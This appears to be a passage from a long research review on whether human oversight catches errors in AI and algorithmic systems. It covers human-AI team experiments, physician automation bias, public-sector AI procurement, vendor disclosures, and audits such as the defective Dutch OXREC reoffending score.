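Most organizations assume that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that results from different tasks could be compared on one scale.

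People with AI help did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). A vendor can therefore truthfully tell a hospital that doctors do better with its product, even if the product would do better alone.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment produced both outcomes with the same design. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule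 the AI.

An organization without evaluation capacity doesn't know which of these situations it is in, so it can't tell whether its reviewers help.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular office, though, because results varied widely between experiments. When the combination of person and AI was compared with the better of the two working alone, about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments instead of chance. Nearly all the experiments left the final decision to a person, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Most tested earlier systems that offered a prediction or a classification. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, such as text or images. In those tasks, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically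 significant.

### What language models have changed

Language models give reasons and sources with their advice, and professionals seem to gain more from them than they did a few years ago. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials. In the earliest, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a trial on patient care, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either of the later trials.

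Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what happened when physicians and a model disagreed. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA's answers included no confidence level. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

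The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician ended up with the right answer in 110 of them. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31. The physicians therefore missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17).

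In 15 of the 17 bad changes, the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians resisted wrong answers in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may have come up on harder questions. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that an office can protect itself by buying a system that cites its sources. A source helps someone check an answer only if that person can tell whether it supports the answer, and the physicians in this study were specialists reading about their own field.

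Training physicians in AI doesn't stop them from overtrusting it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which AI-trained physicians could consult a language model's advice. The advice contained errors for one group and none for the other. The trial enrolled 44 physicians, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary from the Saudi university KAUST.

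KAUST describes the comparison group as unassisted, but the trial's abstract says the group received error-free advice. If the abstract is right, the result is less alarming, because some of the 14 points would be help the physicians missed rather than harm the wrong advice did to their judgment.

KAUST also reports that AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial by the same group. But *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes all 60 participants as trained, so the trial cannot separate the gain due to training from the gain due to the model.

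Evidence on officials is much thinner. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on food benefits in the United States, mentions a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. The evidence on lawyers is mainly records of failure. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites more than 1,500 court cases involving material invented by AI systems. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the failure rate can't be calculated from this number.

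The models in these experiments are also well behind the best ones now available. The physicians in the dermatology study saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, a freely downloadable model. On questions drawn from recent case reports, CORA answered 62.2% correctly when it ran on Llama 4 and 80.5% when it ran on GPT-5. A better model makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

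### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments rely on people to catch algorithmic errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies fail to protect people and also make it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems.

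Green argues that an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result, and that staff with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm doesn't reliably help, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also sees a contradiction when agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

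Green argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS scores in sentencing on the condition that judges used their discretion. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people frequently override it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

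People can sometimes correct algorithms. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People also improved on the AI in the experiments where they were better than it at the task, and the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice that they could check. Oversight can work when the reviewer has knowledge that the system lacks. Green accepts that better design may help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem.

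The point about legitimacy holds despite these objections, because a reviewer who catches some errors can still give an agency an excuse to use a system that makes too many. None of these experiments tests whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, and the Wisconsin and Detroit cases only show how that could happen. But the argument is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that defends a system by pointing to its human reviewers should be able to say what share of errors they catch, and an agency that can't evaluate the system usually can't say. Williams finds the same gap in the New York courts, which tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully but lack evidence on how often the tools fail or how easy the failures are to notice.

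### From the laboratory to the office

Interviews with frontline staff may understate the influence of algorithmic tools, because staff may not notice it. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed people who used three such tools in their public-sector work. Most often they combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Some avoided the tool, and few simply deferred to it. However, Green cites experiments in which a risk score led people to give more weight to risk without realizing it.

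The findings from the Polish job centers described earlier are harder to reconcile with the laboratory results. Dutch citizens rejected the low score almost nine times in ten, while Polish clerks almost never overrode the computer. This may be partly because the Dutch researchers always presented conflicting evidence. The Dutch participants also didn't face the clerks' time pressure or have a supervisor to fear.

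Participants in these experiments usually judge one case, or a short series, without a quota. The school-board participants received the written evaluation with the score and didn't have to request it. In an office, staff have to request the file, read it and perhaps call the family, and they drop this work first when there is a backlog. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who must gather information about families, enter it into algorithms, and do extra work to repair the disruption the systems cause, while under organizational pressure and short of time.

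Participants also see the advice only briefly, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may become more deferential after long experience with a system that performs well. The aircraft experiments could not measure what people do when a system gives no alert. This may be the larger risk for a benefits office, because staff may check only the claims that a fraud score flags.

Most importantly, participants in these experiments do not choose the system, set its threshold or write the rules for overriding it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the commanders who wrote the procedures, not from the soldiers' psychology. They suggest studying this with experiments on teams. To study a benefits office, researchers could give some teams a higher quota, require others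 to justify every override in writing, and count how many planted errors each team catches.

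## Studies of how public bodies buy AI

People in these experiments use a system that someone else chose. In government, purchasing officers, IT managers and department heads make that choice, and researchers have recently begun to interview them and read their paperwork. These studies show how an office can adopt a system without anyone checking it, and what buyers fail to ask. The researchers did not measure how often the systems were wrong or how closely staff followed them, so the studies cannot show how often offices then overtrust their systems or what harm follows.

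### Purchases that skip review

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. In a fully competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals, employees score them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. At each step, someone can ask how often the product is wrong. But city staff get many AI tools in ways that skip some or all of these steps.

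One route is to buy below a cost threshold, which varies by city. Employees can buy what they like under it with a government purchasing card. A procurement director said thresholds let a city "triage risk" by dollar value. This makes sense for office chairs, where a bad purchase costs the city roughly what it paid, but the harm an AI tool can do has little to do with its price. A free chatbot that gives a resident the wrong deadline for an appeal could cause that person to lose months of benefits. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT director in another city said the department often had no idea what others were buying below the threshold.

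Free online services and donated software can escape review in the same way, since no money changes hands. Cities can also adopt a contract that another government has negotiated with the vendor, which employees call "piggybacking". This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the existing terms without adding its own requirements for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how using an existing contract limited FEMA, the federal disaster-relief agency. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities plan for natural hazards, and a new contract would have taken too long. Under the existing contract, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

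Public bodies sometimes acquire AI without deciding to buy it. Vendors add AI features to software that a city already uses, and several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to turn these features off. GAO found that a federal agency's building-maintenance software came with a chatbot the agency had not requested.

Cities can close these gaps. One of the seven sent even donated tools through a central review, and three had set up a separate AI review outside the normal purchasing process. But a review protects a city only if the reviewer can stop the purchase. In a city that required approval, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not stop purchases, which often went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

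Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI tools outside the formal process. Their interviews show how this happens but can't show that it happens with most tools, because nobody counted the purchases. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans toward large cities. Employees of smaller cities more often said they felt behind, so the average American town may be less prepared than the seven cities studied.

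### Questions that buyers do not ask

One team told Johnson and colleagues that it had bought a chatbot service without considering that the chatbot might give incorrect information. Inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The team therefore decided how far to rely on the chatbot without any evidence about its errors. If the chatbot was reliable, the team avoided overtrusting it only by luck.

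IT reviewers normally check things such as security, ease of use, and compatibility with existing systems, which helps explain the omission. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the same interviews, explains that programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand and could, in principle, make it accurate by design. A reviewer used to such software expects occasional bugs but has no habit of asking for an error rate, and vendors often don't volunteer one.

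Asking is not enough if nobody can interpret the answer. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" R-squared measures how much of the variation in some quantity a model predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R-squared is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. Suppose a product predicts how many days a building permit will take, with an R-squared of 0.6. Its typical error is then √(1 − 0.6), or about 63%, of the standard deviation of permit times. With the same R-squared, the typical error is about 6 days in a city where the standard deviation is 10 days, and about 38 days in a city where it is 60. An error of 6 days might be acceptable for telling a builder when to expect an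 answer, but 38 days probably would not be.

Several employees wanted clear guidance on what level of accuracy to accept. A single cutoff could not provide this, as the example of the two cities shows. The specialist needed to know the product's typical error on the city's own permits and, for comparison, the permit clerks' typical error. The vendor could not supply either figure without the city's records.

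GAO found a similar shortage of knowledge at federal agencies, which have more money and staff than most cities. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed said that limited access to experts, such as data scientists, made it hard to buy AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. A team in that position may choose the vendor with the best proposal rather than the one with the best software. GAO selected problems that officials at most of the agencies had raised, then confirmed that all five had them. Its finding shows that these agencies shared the shortage but doesn't measure how severe it was.

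Buyers and vendors also disagree about who should test a system once it is in use. Four of the city employees said they evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought it was the vendor's job. Vendors do know the product better and have the engineers, but they have little incentive to report bad results and often don't know what happened to the people whose cases the system handled. In one city, the vendor of a gunshot detection system provided neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so city staff devised their own measures.

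### What vendors disclose

Many governments now ask vendors to fill in a standard form about their AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group founded in 2023 and made up mostly of American state and local governments, publishes one called the AI FactSheet, which more than 300 public bodies have used. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

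They scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a published transparency rubric. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on use and its limits. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some measure of performance. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test. A claim such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" is hard to use unless the buyer knows which questions the vendor asked and who marked the answers.

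A low score means that a vendor left information out of a public form. The vendor may still have tested its product, and may have given a buyer the results in private, but a buyer who has only the form can't tell whether the vendor tested the product. Missing performance results are also too common to be a useful warning, since a buyer who rejected every vendor that left them out would reject more than half.

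Vendors had good commercial reasons to treat the FactSheet as marketing. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where potential customers may first see a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another answered a question about performance by saying that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Some officials wanted this kind of answer, including a city finance specialist who said they cared about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

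Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain whatever they told a government. Many vendors build their products on another company's model and don't know what data that company trained it on. These are fair explanations for vague answers about methods and training data, but much weaker ones for the missing performance results. A vendor that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can ask it 200 typical questions and publish the share it gets right, without revealing how the chatbot works.

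Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still useful for starting a conversation. One agency's privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Officials can also follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask what the reviewers do and what share of errors they catch. The researchers recommend combining the form with independent audits, trials or tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone.

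This advice is sensible for an agency with someone who can ask follow-up questions. An agency without such a person gains much less, and could even become more likely to overtrust a product if officials take a completed form as proof that someone has examined the product. The coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate. The evidence that dialogue helps comes only from people's accounts of their experience, and nobody has compared purchases made with and without the form. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition, which gave them good access but some reason to look for a constructive role for its work.

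### When staff know and the organization does not

In one case in GAO's report, FEMA staff did notice an AI model's errors. The model assessed damage to buildings from aerial images after disasters. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO warned that colleagues elsewhere in the country might rely on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA had retired the model by February 2026.

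The staff who found the errors may have relied on the model appropriately while colleagues in another region overtrusted it. An organization therefore needs both experts and a way to share what they learn. GAO does not report how often the model was wrong or whether anyone lost aid because of it, so the case shows how overtrust could spread within an agency but does not show that it did.

The VA did better in one respect with a suicide-prevention tool, because it compared the tool with existing solutions. The tool searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis responders could contact them. Officials retired it in January 2023, before it entered full use, because it did not improve on those solutions enough to justify the extra cost. But they did not record what they had learned, although the VA was acquiring several other AI systems for suicide prevention.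 None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed had a policy that required staff to document such lessons. All four agreed to change this.

Cost, which played a part in the VA's decision, is the easiest thing for a buyer without technical staff to judge. The Army rejected a proposal for AI targeting software in combat vehicles with license fees of more than $500 million a year. City employees also told Johnson and colleagues that they had turned down AI products as too expensive. Buyers often describe success in terms of money and time as well. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* praises the US Medicare agency for a chatbot that cut the time to create a support ticket from 20 minutes to one, and for a tool that saves about $3 million a month. These gains are large, but a manager would also need to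 know the tools' error rates to judge how far to rely on them.

GAO reviewed 13 acquisitions and 44 contracts and other agreements, which it chose for their variety, so its findings do not represent the whole government. One agency, the Defense Department, improved with practice. It began Maven, a program that finds potential military targets in images, without clear requirements, and officials then found they could not hold vendors to their promises. Later, the program gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. Maven also had computer scientists and test specialists, whom a town council is unlikely to have.

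### How many bodies lack the capacity

Eighty-seven British government bodies answered a survey in autumn 2023 for the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Thirty-two had deployed AI. Of all respondents, 70% said that difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting it, and 30% had risk and quality assurance processes that explicitly covered AI.

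The 30% figure includes bodies that had not deployed AI and might not need such a process yet. But only about 26 of the 87 bodies had one, so at least six of the 32 that had deployed AI did not. Only 15 of the 32 said they always or usually identified uses of AI at the level of the whole organization before deployment. The survey excluded AI features that come with existing software and employees' own use of public chatbots, so it missed two of the ways AI tools come into use without review.

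Some organizations that lack the skilled staff to evaluate AI hold back from using it instead of overtrusting it. The British bodies described this shortage as a reason for not adopting AI, and officials at the US cybersecurity agency told GAO that a lack of experts delayed their work.

A Dutch survey came closer to measuring whether organizations know how well their AI systems work. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organizations listed 433 systems that they were using or had used, many of them experimental. For more than half of these systems, they had not weighed the risks against the benefits. According to NL Times (2024), the organizations did not know whether 42 (35%) of the 120 systems in regular use were meeting expectations. They said most of the others were performing as well as expected or better.

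That 35% doesn't measure overtrust, because an organization that doesn't know how well a system performs might still check every output before acting on it. The favorable reports on the other systems don't prove that those systems perform well, since the testing trap could also produce favorable reports.

More recent surveys suggest that use of AI is growing quickly while preparation remains uneven. In *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*, Eichler (2026) describes a study led by Heriot-Watt University, which found that many of the 208 UK councils it covered were still at the earliest stages of digital development. Scottish councils benefited from national programs. A Local Government Association survey, covered in The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*, found that the share of councils not using AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year. In New Zealand, the Government Digital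 Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses, up from 272 in the previous survey, even though fewer organizations took part.

Counting an organization's AI uses or rating its readiness is a poor way to measure how well it can evaluate AI systems. Researchers could do better by surveying organizations about when they last measured a system's error rate, how many of their own cases they used, and what they did with the result.

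### What a buyer can fix from the outside

An organization that finds errors in a system it has bought usually can't change the model, only what it does with the outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses a commercial *early warning system*, which predicts which students are unlikely to finish their programs so that advisors can offer help. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica, treated it as closed, and tried six published methods for making its predictions fairer without altering the model.

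The replica flagged 24.4% of domestic students as at risk, but only 8.4% of international students. It missed many students who later failed to finish, including 43.8% of those who were domestic and 56.3% of those who were international. Three of the methods changed these figures as follows:

| Adjustment | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic non-finishers missed | International non-finishers missed |
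|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reclassify borderline students by group | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Correct predictions that seem biased | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Set thresholds to flag about half of each group | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The first two adjustments widened the gap in flagging that they were supposed to narrow. Both treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged and made them less likely to be flagged. The system already flagged these students less often, so the adjustments made it miss more of those who needed help. When the researchers favored domestic students instead, the borderline method cut the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points but raised the share of domestic non-finishers missed to 49.9%. The method for correcting biased predictions had no effect when domestic students were favored.

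Setting thresholds to flag about half of each group caught most students who needed help, but it flagged more students than the college's advisors could handle. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Two other methods barely changed the predictions.

The remaining method shows how an adjustment can encourage overtrust. It was designed to recognize successful men and women equally often, and it correctly classified more than 99% of both, but only by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of non-finishers it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. A manager who tracked only that measure of fairness would see a great improvement and might rely on the system more, even though it had become worse at finding students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call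 this "fairness theatre".

Moving a threshold adds no information. If a model gives the same score to a student who will finish and one who won't, no threshold can separate them. By moving thresholds, a buyer can only trade one kind of error for the other within each group. To reduce both kinds, it needs better predictions, which usually means a better model or better data.

The researchers acknowledge that the exact error rates apply only to this replica. A vendor's system might do better or worse. The two misdirected adjustments also depended on the researchers' decision to treat small groups as disadvantaged. A college that knew its students well could have chosen differently, but only if it had noticed the problem.

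The study also shows that a buyer can measure a model's errors even if the vendor keeps its workings secret. The researchers needed only the system's predictions, the students' groups and their eventual results to calculate how many non-finishers it missed, and a college has all of these. Gaps in a college's own records may be a greater obstacle. This college did not record which students had received help, so a student who finished because an advisor stepped in would look like a false alarm.

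If the measurements are bad, the college still depends on the vendor to improve the model. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that include regular audits and a right to have the model retrained. A buyer has to negotiate these rights before signing, but the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign before they could use the systems. Several employees regretted the terms only after problems appeared.

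## Audits of AI systems in use

Interviews with buyers show which questions an organization failed to ask about an AI system, but not the answers. Inspectors and public auditors can sometimes find those answers because they can read the system's code, interview its users and demand internal records. In the Netherlands, one such inspection found that a risk score had been wrong since its first day of use, even though the organization using it had commissioned a scientific test of it beforehand.

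### A reoffending score that never worked as designed

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment would make another offense less likely. In 2018 they began using OXREC, a tool developed at Oxford University. It uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, income and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of reoffending within one or two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. Officers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

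The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the software for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("Risky use of algorithms") and concluded that it had never made a correct prediction. The inspectors meant that its results always differed from those the developers' formula would have given. They did not check who went on to reoffend. They found three defects in the code:

- The software swapped two formulas, one for prisoners and one for people outside prison. It therefore overestimated the risk for people outside prison and underestimated it for prisoners.
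- It counted anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a person outside prison. By luck, the swap then gave these people the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. If a programmer had corrected only the swap, they would have started getting the wrong formula.
- It used the wrong weight for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of 0.571, when estimating the risk of any new offense. OXREC adds up a weight for each fact and multiplies an underlying rate of reoffending by *e* raised to the total. Drug misuse should have multiplied the rate by *e*^0.571, or about 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67.

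The probation service had also left out two facts that the original score used. It dropped migration background to avoid illegal discrimination, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, matching the share of migrants among prisoners in the original data. It had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software treated everyone as free of it, which lowered the scores of people who had such an illness. Such substitutions can work for an average across thousands of people, but they distort individual scores. Removing a fact properly requires recalculating all the weights, because each weight depends on the others.

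OXREC's weights came from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, whereas the Dutch service also scores suspects who have not been convicted. Before adopting OXREC, the service had the developers test it on 15,401 Dutch people. OXREC greatly overestimated how many would reoffend, so the developers lowered everyone's result by the same factor. It also ranked people less accurately, with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Different definitions may have contributed, since having a job originally meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and raising children.

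This test was a form of local validation, which many buyers never do. It could not reveal the software defects because it examined the developers' model, not the program that officers would use. Someone at the service could have caught the defects by entering ten invented people into the program and comparing its scores with those given by the developers' formula.

### How large the errors were

The inspectors calculated each prediction twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it. This table shows how the software's results differed from the intended ones:

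| Prediction | Right risk category | Category too low | Category too high | Average underestimate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offense | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 4.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Violent offense | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the results would have fallen into another category, usually a higher one. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead says that the service assessed the risk incorrectly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which the report does not support. The state secretary for justice also used the figures of 21% and 6% in written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

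The inspectors calculated the 21% from all 2.9 million or so possible combinations of answers, counting each equally, rather than from real recommendations. Half of these combinations describe women and half describe people who misuse drugs, whatever the proportions among real clients. The inspectors also counted the omission of migration background as an error, although the service had a legal reason for it. The number of people who got the wrong category each year could therefore be much higher or lower than about 9,000, the result of multiplying 21% by 43,500. The service could get a better estimate by running its stored answers through the correct formula, though it never recorded severe mental illness.

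### Why probation officers did not notice

The service required officers to use OXREC in every case. The software automatically put the score into the officer's report, then immediately asked for the officer's final judgment. Officers could disagree with the score but had to give reasons.

An internal training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss. It also said that if OXREC rated the risk as low and the officer thought it was medium, the officer could check whether the score was a point or two below the medium category and adjust their own judgment accordingly. OXREC's estimates of general reoffending were off by about five points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

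Officers also did not learn when the score was less reliable. The software did not show which facts had raised or lowered it, and the service did not explain the score's limits well enough for officers to judge its reliability. An officer with a psychotic client had no good way of knowing that the score ignored psychosis.

The officers' final judgments matched OXREC in 78% of cases, but like the Polish clerks' low override rate, this figure does not measure how often they deferred to it. Some of the five officers told the inspectors in interviews that they gave OXREC as much weight as their own assessment, or that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. An earlier university study found that the score and the person's criminal record influenced officers' judgments most, although its researchers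 did not consider the score decisive.

The service missed another chance to find the defects in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC's neighborhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighborhood score changed results by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors point out that such a small effect makes it hard to justify using the score at all. Over the next five years, the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. If it had tested the software in response to the warning, it might also have found the swapped formulas.

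Nobody measured how the defects affected officers' advice or judges' decisions. The inspectors found references to OXREC in 97 published court rulings, so the scores reached judges. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of OXREC, but thought it very unlikely, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Westerik's basis for thinking so is unclear, because the state secretary told parliament that the service cannot reconstruct what officers would have advised with correct scores.

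The score, though faulty, may still have been more accurate than officers working alone. But the service overtrusted its software, whatever individual officers did, because it had not checked whether the software worked and so had no good grounds for telling officers to doubt themselves rather than the score.

The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025, but the service did not pause OXREC until February 12, 2026. The state secretary explained that the service first had to prepare new working arrangements to protect the quality of the advice. At the usual rate, officers would have used OXREC about 25,000 more times in those seven months. The service had begun correcting the software by then, so some of those scores may have been better. Even so, the delay shows how hard it is to stop relying on a system when an organization has no plan for working without it.

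### Hotline workers who overrode a faulty score

Staff sometimes resist a broken system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County that Green cites as an example of people correcting an algorithm. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. The tool gives the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical glitch corrupted some of the tool's input data, so it displayed some wrong scores.

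The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study does not show that they knew about the glitch, and they may have had good reasons of their own for deciding differently. It also does not show whether each override was best for the child, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction.

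The hotline workers and the Dutch officers both had information of their own, so lack of information does not explain the difference between them. The hotline workers had the call and the county's records on the family. If the screen showed a low score for a family with a long history of serious reports, a worker could see that something was odd. The Dutch officers collected information about their clients' work, housing and attitudes before they ran OXREC.

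The officers had no correct scores to compare with the faulty ones. The glitch in Allegheny County corrupted only some scores, so a badly wrong one could stand out. But OXREC's results had been wrong for everyone from the start, usually by a few percentage points. An officer who sees 34% instead of 39% has no reason to suspect an error, and officers often never find out whether a client reoffends. The podcast's coin-toss comparison also discouraged them from trusting any doubts they had.

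Staff can catch errors that make a single case look strange, but they are unlikely to notice an error that shifts every score slightly. An organization can find that kind of error only by testing the software, however experienced its staff are.

### Algorithms across the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms used by the Dutch government against a list of basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Three met all the requirements and six did not. One of the six assessed the quality of passport photographs. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the algorithm's development and management, and could not independently verify that it judged the photographs correctly. The office might not have known, for example, if the algorithm rejected good photographs of people with dark skin more often than those of other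 people.

The auditors deliberately chose systems that affected many people or carried a high risk of irresponsible use, so the two-thirds failure rate is probably higher than a random sample of Dutch government algorithms would show. The failures also varied. At three of the agencies, which handle business support, housing benefits and state pensions, the auditors highlighted weak IT controls, such as not knowing which employees could access the algorithm and its data. This is a serious security problem, but it doesn't show that the agencies made wrong decisions.

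The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2024 survey, which found that organizations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their AI systems, avoided this kind of selection by asking about every system. But a survey depends on organizations' own answers, and the court concluded that they have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Under European law, high-risk systems must meet extra conditions. The probation service told the inspectors that OXREC was not an AI system because it does not keep learning from new data. The inspectorate disagreed and considers it high-risk. A survey could miss a system like this if it relies on organizations to recognize their own AI systems.

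The organizations also said that 82 of 141 discontinued systems had performed as expected or better. Some of these may have been good systems that nobody had the capacity to develop further. But an organization that had set no goals in advance had little besides its staff's impressions to judge performance by.

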